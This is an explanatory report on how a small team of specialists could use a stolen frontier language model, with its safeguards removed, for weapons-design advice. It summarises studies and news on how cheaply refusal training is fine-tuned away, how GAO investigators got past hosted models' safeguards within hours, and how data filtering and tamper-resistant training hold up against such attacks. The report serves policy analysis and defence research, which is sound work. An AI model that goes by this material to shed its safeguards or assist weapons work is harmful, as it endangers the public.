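# Small expert teams using a stolen frontier AI model for weapons design advice

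## What is the scenario, and how does it differ from other misuse of AI?

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. The most capable ones, called frontier models, can work through problems in science and engineering well enough to help professionals. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and mostly sell access over the internet. One long-standing worry is that somebody could use a frontier model to help develop a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In the scenario treated here, someone steals a copy of a frontier model from the developer's computers, removes whatever makes it decline dangerous requests, and gives it to a few trained scientists or engineers, who consult it in private for as long as they like.

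### Weights, copies and safeguards

Stealing a model means stealing its weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows. During training, which is long and expensive, the developer's computers have the model predict enormous amounts of text and correct the weights slightly after each batch of errors. The finished weights are stored in very large files that can be copied like any others, and a complete copy works as well as the original.

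Running a finished model to get answers is a separate activity called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, which are somewhat shorter on average than an English word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The cost therefore depends mostly on how much text the model processes. A few people need far less hardware than a company with millions of customers, which needs huge data centres, but they still need machines with enough memory to hold the model.

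Customers of a hosted model send text to the provider's computers and get text back, but they never receive the weights. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without telling anybody, duplicate it, pass it on, or alter it by fine-tuning (training it further on a small amount of new data). The developer cannot recall the copy. The weights do not include the training data, the developer's software or any later version of the model, so a thief who wants those has to steal them too.

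Developers put their protections in two places. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and its effect is stored in the model's weights. Serving-side safeguards are the filters, account checks and monitoring that the provider runs around the model on its own computers. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, encountered both in the spring of 2026, when they covertly sought help with planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they met refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. Only the provider can suspend an account, but a refusal may come from either the weights or a filter, and the user often cannot tell which. The difference matters a great deal after a theft, because the stolen copy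 keeps its refusal training, which the holder is free to try to undo, but does not include the provider's filters and account checks.

### What defines the scenario

In this scenario, someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model, removed the safeguards, and runs the model on hardware that the developer does not control. The users are already specialists, with training and work experience in a field relevant to the weapon. They make few enough queries that one or a few running copies of the model can handle them.

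"Modest" needs a scale. Five specialists who each put 200 questions a day to a model, every day for a year, would produce 365,000 exchanges. That is a very busy team, and the total is still tiny beside the traffic of a commercial service or the copying campaigns described below. (If the specialists let the model work alone on long tasks, each exchange can of course use much more computing than a short answer would.)

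Other kinds of misuse share some of these features, and press reports about "stolen AI" often mean one of them.

The most familiar other misuse is tricking a hosted model. The GAO investigators got past the protections on each of the four platforms in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained usable information from every one. A team could still have reasons to go to the trouble of stealing weights. The GAO's two test cases were an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, and the agency cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A stolen copy also removes the provider, which can keep records of the conversation, close the account, tell the authorities and fix the weakness. A team that wants months of detailed consultation from a hosted model has to keep getting past a company that may be watching.

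Criminals also steal access to hosted models without stealing the models themselves. Researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant described a trade in stolen keys, the digital credentials that let a customer's software use a model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The weights never left the provider's computers. The reseller that this thief supplied has had several outages, probably because victims noticed the break-ins and cancelled the keys, but no one can cut off access to stolen weights this way.

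Downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, comes much closer to the stolen-model scenario. No provider stands between the user and the model, and the user can alter it at will. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless". The stolen model differs mainly in capability. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, concedes that its model trails the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but claims that it beats some closed frontier models in certain categories. Because anyone can already download open-weight models for free, the value of a stolen model to someone seeking weapons advice depends on how much more capable it is.

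Most of the recent official alarm about AI theft concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) traced the original form to work by Google researchers in 2015 and said it is now commonly used to make synthetic training data. She noted that academic researchers distil the major companies' models, and that the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. The dispute is over competitors who do it secretly and on a very large scale. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of doing this in a memo to federal agencies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

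In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. According to Just Security, Anthropic had earlier said that three of the six had sent Claude more than 16 million queries through at least 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The busy team of five in the example above would need more than forty years to send that many.

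Distillation and weight theft differ in their results as well as their scale. A company that distils a model gets training data, which it must then use to train its own model with its own chips and engineers. How closely that model resembles the original depends on the skill and money that went into it. A thief with the weights has the original immediately. The defences also differ. The three agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another, but these measures work only on services the companies run themselves.

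The two are still connected through open weights. The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot then published for anyone to download. In a November joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, distillation is narrowing the gap between the models a small team can download and those it would have to steal.

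Finally, the scenario differs from misuse by novices, who want instructions because they do not know how to proceed. Much of the public debate about AI and weapons is about novices. Specialists know the literature of their field, can recognise many wrong answers, and have at least some of the tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing, that written instructions convey badly. They may need a model less than novices do and still be able to do more with its answers, so findings about novices do not apply directly to specialists.

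### Uplift depends on the comparison

The usual term for how much a model helps is uplift. It means how much better people do a task with the model than the same people would do with the other resources open to them. If *R* stands for those other resources (books, colleagues, search engines, other AI models) and success has a clear definition, then:

uplift = P(success with the model and *R*) − P(success with *R* alone)

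*P* is the probability of success, but the same logic applies if a researcher measures hours saved or the quality of the result instead. The quantity is always a difference, so it can't be calculated until someone specifies what *R* includes.

Tax advice provides a harmless example, with invented numbers. Three experienced accountants have one day to answer 100 questions about a foreign country's inheritance tax. They get 40 right from memory and 75 with the statutes and a search engine. Adding a free open-weight model raises the score to 85, and replacing that model with a frontier model raises it to 88. For the same people and questions, the uplift from the same frontier model is therefore 48 points over memory alone, 13 points over the statutes and search engine, and 3 points over the setup with the free model.

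The last comparison is the relevant one for a stolen model, because the thief could download an openly available model instead. But a small gain in the average score doesn't show whether the three extra answers were minor or had held up the whole job. The gain also depends on who is tested. First-year students might go from 5 correct answers to 60 with the same frontier model, and we would learn very little about the accountants from that.

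The GAO tests showed that the safeguards on hosted models can fail, but did not establish how much the models helped the investigators. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, which the agency judged largely viable. MeriTalk describes no comparison group that attempted the same work without AI. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, and the agency agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

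### What is on the public record

Members of Congress have pressed the companies about theft of model weights at least twice in 2026. In April, a group of senators wrote to the heads of nine AI companies. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies to notify the government of security threats. The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, a question quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

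The second approach came from Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House select committee on China. In letters dated 30 September, he asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. Reuters first reported the letters on 1 October. Alexandra Alper's article, published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasted the many reported cases of distillation with the few known cases in which malicious actors had stolen weights, but did not name any of those thefts.

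No developer appears to have disclosed a theft of frontier weights between then and early December 2026. The closest case is the prosecution of an OpenAI engineer. On 30 September the company's security staff found a hidden recording device in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings, and federal prosecutors later charged the engineer with illegally intercepting conversations. Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. His attorney has denied suggestions of foreign involvement.

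The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened. The public learns about thefts of weights mostly from the companies that suffer them, and a company may fail to notice a theft or keep quiet about it. After the recorder came to light, The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported accounts from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They described years of internal warnings from staff that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about the company's technology with relative ease. Those warnings concerned code and research documents more than weights, and OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

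Nobody has publicly documented the full scenario, in which a small team of specialists uses a stolen frontier model, with its safeguards removed, to work on a weapon. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments on open-weight models, trials that measure how much AI helps people with scientific tasks, misuse that providers have caught on their own services, and the history of weapons programmes that had no AI.

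## Which safeguards survive the theft, and how cheaply can the rest be removed?

A stolen model keeps its refusal training but not the provider's filters and account checks. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, and removing the model's refusals does not supply what was left out.

For any one dangerous question, a short formula separates these effects:

P(useful answer) = P(the model answers) × P(the answer is right, if the model answers)

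Filters and refusals lower the chance that a model answers a dangerous question, and gaps in its knowledge lower the chance that the answer is right. In an invented example, a model answers only 2% of dangerous questions but would get 60% of them right if it tried, so a user gets a useful answer 1.2% of the time. Removing the refusals raises that to 60% without adding to the model's knowledge.

### Filters and account checks

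Stealing the weights removes the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, with no further work. Even a developer that publishes filters alongside an open-weight model cannot make anyone use them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Some of the most capable commercial models depend heavily on these safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 automatically hands certain requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's *System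 Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. A thief who copied that model's weights would get the full model without the rerouting.

For theft, the risk assessments that matter are those made with the safeguards off. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology questions, reports that Anthropic judged that even Opus 4.8 needed strengthened protections because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. The model stayed below the company's higher threshold, which concerns help to experts and novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold either, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could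 "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the company's biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on fixed sets of questions about expert-level biology. Its results on longer, step-by-step tasks were strong but less conclusive, and neither set of results measures uplift.

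SecureBio's survey of refusals, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, found the strongest guardrails in a handful of highly capable closed models. Theft therefore makes the most difference with those models, since removing weak protections from an open-weight model changes little.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds to such requests, usually without changing what it has learned about chemistry or biology.

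Similarly, a pharmacist whose employer forbids certain topics can discuss them without retraining if she moves to a pharmacy that has no such rule.

Anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and this takes little training because the model already knows the science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that further training for innocent purposes can also undo a model's safeguards by accident.

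The first good cost figures come from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), who studied Llama-2-70B, then the largest language model with public weights, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They estimated that training the model would have cost an individual about $3 million to $6 million in rented computing. Training the refusals out had cost about $200, at least 15,000 times less. Altered versions of a smaller model in the same family had appeared within two days of Meta's release.

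Seventeen volunteers, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, then asked both versions openly malicious questions. The original almost always refused and the altered one nearly always tried to answer, but no volunteer got enough information to succeed. All of them used both models, so the study had no group working without AI and could not measure uplift. It is still good evidence that the refusals can be removed cheaply.

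In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the protections from a newer Meta model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, said in the report that removing protections once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for an average one. Many users of open-weight models don't have to remove the protections themselves, because other people have already shared thousands of altered versions.

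### Removing refusals and raising capability

Removing refusals gives the holder only the abilities the model already has. A more ambitious holder might also train the model to do dangerous work better. OpenAI examined both possibilities in August 2025, while deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by counting how often the finished model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that a determined attacker would modify the model. They therefore made dangerous versions of gpt-oss, which they did not release, and measured how capable these were. They assumed an attacker with AI expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who still could not have built such a model from scratch.

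The researchers first removed the model's refusals. The altered model refused almost no dangerous requests and did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, using a version of o3 that did not refuse for the biology tests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on all the others. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already classed o3 as below its "High" level of biological risk. The altered gpt-oss generally outscored three open-weight models from Chinese companies, though often by small margins. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little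 to the biological capability already available to the public but would not push it beyond what the leading models could already do, and OpenAI released the model.

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and letting the model search the web. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version exceeded the approximate score of human experts. The extra training in hacking achieved little, and taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at each biology question didn't help. The attacker can therefore raise the first factor in the formula above from near zero to near one quite easily, but the second is much harder to raise when the developer has already trained the model intensively.

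Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Their specialised training data was small and patchy, their tools were simple, and longer retraining might have added more capability. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the results were noisy. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so those models could be more dangerous than their scores suggest, which somewhat strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little. Another limit is that the company was studying its own product.

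A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it gives novices meaningful help towards known biological threats. A model below that level could still be useful to specialists, but the study did not test this.

Comparing a model with what is already available can also hide a gradual rise in capability. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking alarming. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) discusses the same results in light of this warning. On one of the biological tests, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model, other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

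Few developers seem to have repeated the exercise. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release. A policy review, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model's weights. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish it, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on hacking.

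Meta says it tested its Muse Spark model for threats including chemical and biological ones, before and after applying protections. The model tested before protections is closer to what a thief would have, but those tests don't show what the thief could turn it into with further training. So there is little public evidence on how much weapons-relevant science an altered version of a 2026 open-weight model could do.

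### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering the training text targets the second factor in the formula. If it works, a holder who removes the refusals gets a model that complies but lacks the information needed to answer.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first used a keyword search to remove documents related to dangerous biology. In one version, a small classifier then let harmless documents back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

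The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves, but correct answers tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. In the original question set, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and their scores on subjects unrelated to biology did not fall.

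The team then tested the filtered models as an attacker would, by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The retraining ran for 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. The filtered models held up well throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with defences added after training. Earlier studies had run less demanding tests. Still, each attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost a tiny fraction of the millions of dollars that OpenAI's researchers assumed their attacker could spend.

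The filtered models' second weakness was that they could make good use of a passage containing the answer when given one. A defence added after training stopped this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both supplied the passage and retrained the model.

This matters more with specialists than with novices, because specialists know which papers to supply. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model which depends on search results probably offers limited uplift, since the user could read the results directly. That is a fair answer if the user only wants facts, but a specialist may want the model to compare ten papers, spot an inconsistency or reason about a problem that none of them covers. It is an open question whether a model that lacks knowledge of a field can do this about as well as one that has it, and Casper and colleagues were not aware of any direct test on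 large models.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was less drastic and had little visible effect. The company reused its existing filters for hazardous material and roughly halved several collections of biology-related text. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been cut this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues infer from the two studies that filtering can work but may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They read the wider literature as showing that filtering gives more durable protection when it covers a whole field of science than when it targets a niche topic or a behaviour such as refusing.

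For models trained on biological data instead of language, however, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had filtered out.

Ethayarajh raised a different doubt, that filtering could leave a model with too little knowledge to recognise malicious use. This matters for a hosted model but hardly matters after a theft, because whoever holds the model intends to remove its refusals anyway.

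Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this protection a stolen frontier model would have. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that some developers report filtering their training text but do not publish their methods or how well they work. Thorough filtering also makes a model less useful to customers such as biologists and chemists, who need some of the same knowledge for legitimate work.

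O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could get around this by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database open only to trusted customers. A thief who took only the weights would not have the database, though specialists might be able to replace part of it from their own libraries.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers start with a model that has learned the material and try to make its protections harder to reverse. Some train the model against simulated attacks, hoping that real ones will fail. Others attempt "unlearning", which means suppressing or scrambling specific knowledge inside a finished model.

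Defences meant to survive retraining have a poor record so far. Teams that propose them often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes developers reluctant to use them. UK AISI says a few dozen examples are enough to undo current methods within minutes. The main defence that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering failed quickly even when they retrained the model on ordinary, harmless text.

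Such defences can only make tampering more expensive, because enough retraining on enough data will undo any of them. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That might discourage a curious amateur, but no defence published so far comes close to making tampering expensive enough to discourage an organisation that has already broken into a leading AI company.

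### From published tests to a stolen frontier model

Most of these experiments used models much smaller or weaker than the ones a thief would want. The filtering study used models with 6.9 billion parameters, and gpt-oss has about 120 billion. The leading American companies generally do not disclose the size of their best models. Some of the findings apply to those models better than others do.

The serving-side safeguards do not survive the theft, because they run on the provider's own systems. Whoever holds the stolen model could probably remove its refusals too. People have done this to open-weight models from Llama 2 in 2023 to gpt-oss in 2025, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss with its latest safety methods. Refusals can be removed because they come from a short course of training added after a much longer one, and this explanation does not depend on the model's size. OpenAI's non-refusing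 version of o3 also shows that a closed frontier model can work well without refusals. It is weaker evidence about a theft, though, because a developer has its own training software and all the earlier versions of the model, while a thief may have only the finished weights.

The cost is more of a guess. If it rose in proportion to size, a model a hundred times as large as Llama-2-70B would need about $20,000 of computing, compared with $200 for Llama-2-70B. The actual cost could be considerably higher, because the holder would need enough machines to load and retrain the model, software to replace whatever the thief left behind, and engineers who have worked with very large models. No public community would have already prepared an altered version.

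A small team of weapons specialists is unlikely to include engineers who can remove the model's refusals. But someone only has to do this once, and the thief or a government that supports the team could do it and hand over the altered weights.

The capability scores from the gpt-oss study do not apply to a stolen frontier model, because they describe an open-weight model from 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had already passed the experts' scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets. Someone with frontier weights would also have less reason to attempt the study's expensive second step, since the developer has already done most of the work of making the model capable.

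The filtering results are the hardest to extend. Larger models can learn more from each document, so developers may have to filter more strictly, and researchers do not yet know how much dangerous knowledge a model can infer from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only biology. Relying on filtering to stop a stolen frontier model from answering chemical or nuclear questions therefore means extrapolating to both a much larger model and a different science.

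## How much computing does expert consultation need, and do chip controls limit it?

A team with a stolen model needs machines with enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to generate the text the team requests.

### Speed

Suppose that five specialists each send the model 100 queries a day, half as many as in the earlier example of a very busy team, and that each query takes 10,000 tokens. Those tokens include the question, the answer, and the reasoning that current models write before answering, which is often the longest part.

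5 × 100 × 10,000 = 5,000,000 tokens a day

5,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 58 tokens a second

In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia said that one server with eight of its H200 chips could produce up to 3,872 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At that speed the server would finish the team's daily workload in about 22 minutes.

Five people would not get that speed, however. For each new token, the chips have to read a large part of the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many conversations at once. A server therefore reaches its top speed only when it is handling a lot of conversations together. The specialists also work during the day, and 5 million tokens in eight hours comes to 174 a second. But even if the server managed only a tenth of Nvidia's figure, or 387 tokens a second, it would still be more than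 twice as fast as the team needs. (The tenth is an assumption, chosen to be cautious.)

### Memory

The weights have to fit in the machine's memory whether the team asks one question a week or a thousand an hour. The amount needed is simple to work out:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, is a useful reference point, with about a trillion parameters. Its weights need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, 1,000 at one byte, and 500 at half a byte. Using fewer bytes rounds each parameter more coarsely, which can make the model somewhat less accurate. A typical laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The eight chips in Nvidia's example have about 1,130 gigabytes in total, so the model fits at one byte per parameter but not at two. The remaining memory has to hold the intermediate results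 that the software keeps for each open conversation.

Many large models need a lot of memory but not much calculation. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters to produce each token, but all of them must be kept in memory because the next token may need different ones. A small team is therefore likely to be limited by memory before processing speed.

The sizes of the best American models are mostly undisclosed, so outsiders can't say how many servers a stolen one would need. A model with five trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill more than four of these eight-chip servers and need a fifth for working space, for a total of 40 chips. That is still a small installation, though well beyond a desktop computer.

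### When a small team runs short of chips

The example assumes short consultations. Specialists might instead let the model work alone for hours, searching documents, writing and running software, and checking its own results. Such a run can use ten or a hundred times as many tokens as a single answer. Here is what that does to the number of eight-chip servers, if the work is spread over the whole day:

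| Tokens per query | Tokens a day | Average tokens a second | Servers at Nvidia's top speed | Servers at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 million | 58 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 50 million | 579 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 million | 5,787 | 1.5 | 15 |

One server can therefore handle somewhere between 7 and 67 times the original use, or about 33 million to 335 million tokens a day, depending on how efficiently it runs. Somewhere in that range, the team's use would no longer be "a modest number of queries". Heavy use would keep many runs open at once and bring the server closer to its top speed, but long runs also take up more memory and slow it down. The number of messages real users have sent, covered later with the detected cases, is a better guide to actual behaviour than any of these assumptions.

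Slow hardware is also a less serious problem than too little memory, because it only delays answers, while a server without enough memory can't run the model at all. In the last row of the table, a team with one server running at a tenth of Nvidia's speed would need 15 days to get through one day's queries. That would hamper a project that depends on long agent runs, but the team could choose its questions more carefully. Extra computing also doesn't always produce better answers, as the repeated attempts in the gpt-oss study showed.

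Chips become a firm limit for much larger uses, such as serving thousands of users, keeping thousands of agents running, or training a successor to the stolen model.

### What the export controls are for

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said in 2024 that the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) quotes the bureau as citing threats from "both AI training and inference at scale".

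Consultation takes far less computing than training. A common rule of thumb is that a model does about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. For Kimi K2 that is about 64 billion operations a token, so a year of the five specialists' queries would take roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. American rules have used 10²⁶ operations, more than 800,000 times that amount, as a marker for the most advanced training runs.

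Large-scale inference also needs many chips, because the model must produce many answers at once. An army would need this, for example, if it wanted a model to sift everything its sensors collect.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world, and to the models themselves, through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule BIS announced on 13 January 2025. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes the rule's three groups of countries: trusted allies got easier access to chips, adversaries faced strict denials, and the rest got quotas.

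The quotas did not apply to small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that low-volume orders, such as those from universities, would not require a licence. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, from the law firm Faegre Drinker, put the limit at 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per recipient per year. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 or H200 chip has a TPP of about 16,000, so the exception covered about 1,700 of them, or more than 200 of the servers in the example. BIS judged that this amount posed no significant risk to national security, at least outside the countries already under stricter controls.

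The Framework also put the first export control on model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial for most destinations. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful published one. BIS did not think any existing model was covered, but expected the most advanced models to reach the threshold soon.

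The licence requirement would have done little to prevent theft directly, because it restrains developers who want to place a copy of their model in a foreign data centre, and a thief would ignore it. The Framework's security conditions for approved data centres were more relevant because they could have made a copy held abroad harder to steal.

The Framework, including its control on model weights, was never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had given exporters 120 days before most of the requirements applied. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) quoted the Commerce Department as saying that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026),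 the formal repeal of the whole Framework took effect eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026.

### The rules in force in late 2026

The older chip controls stayed in force throughout. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

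In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips up to roughly the level of the H200. The exporter must certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen the people who use them remotely. BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips.

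The main purpose of the November rule is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of computing power in third countries instead of importing chips, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide such a company with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, and the control can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned recipients.

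The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

### Why limits on quantity miss a single server

An eight-chip server is about 1% of the November threshold, and the 40 chips for a five-trillion-parameter model would be about 5%. Even at a tenth of the speed of Nvidia's chips, 750 chips could handle more than 600 times the five specialists' original use. Limits designed to catch industrial quantities of computing will therefore miss their project.

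The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply to chips going to China and other restricted destinations, so in principle even a single server needs a licence. In practice, a government with an AI industry already has far more chips than a small team needs, some of them bought legally. One server's worth of diverted chips is also much harder to find than a data centre's worth of them. Export controls were never meant to stop a team from using computers that are already in the United States.

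BIS can also act on the purpose of a transaction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning that supplying computing power to train AI models for companies in China and other embargoed countries is a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction. This kind of control applies regardless of quantity, but only works if the supplier has some reason to suspect the purpose. The warning was about training, which a team with stolen weights can skip.

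Chip controls may well slow a country's large-scale AI development even if a five-person team there can still get enough computing to consult a model. The team's use of a model is therefore not evidence of whether the controls achieve their main purpose. Judging that would require knowing how many advanced models Chinese companies have trained, how good those models are, and how widely the companies can offer them.

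Chip controls may make theft more attractive, since someone who cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model has more to gain by stealing one. The controls would still limit a thief with only a few dozen chips, who could consult the model but could not offer it to a whole country's scientists or train the next generation of models. A later section discusses whether private consultation alone has much strategic value.

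### Small models and the case against compute thresholds

Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues more broadly against relying on limits on computing power. Puri's paper is about models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can increasingly run on consumer devices.

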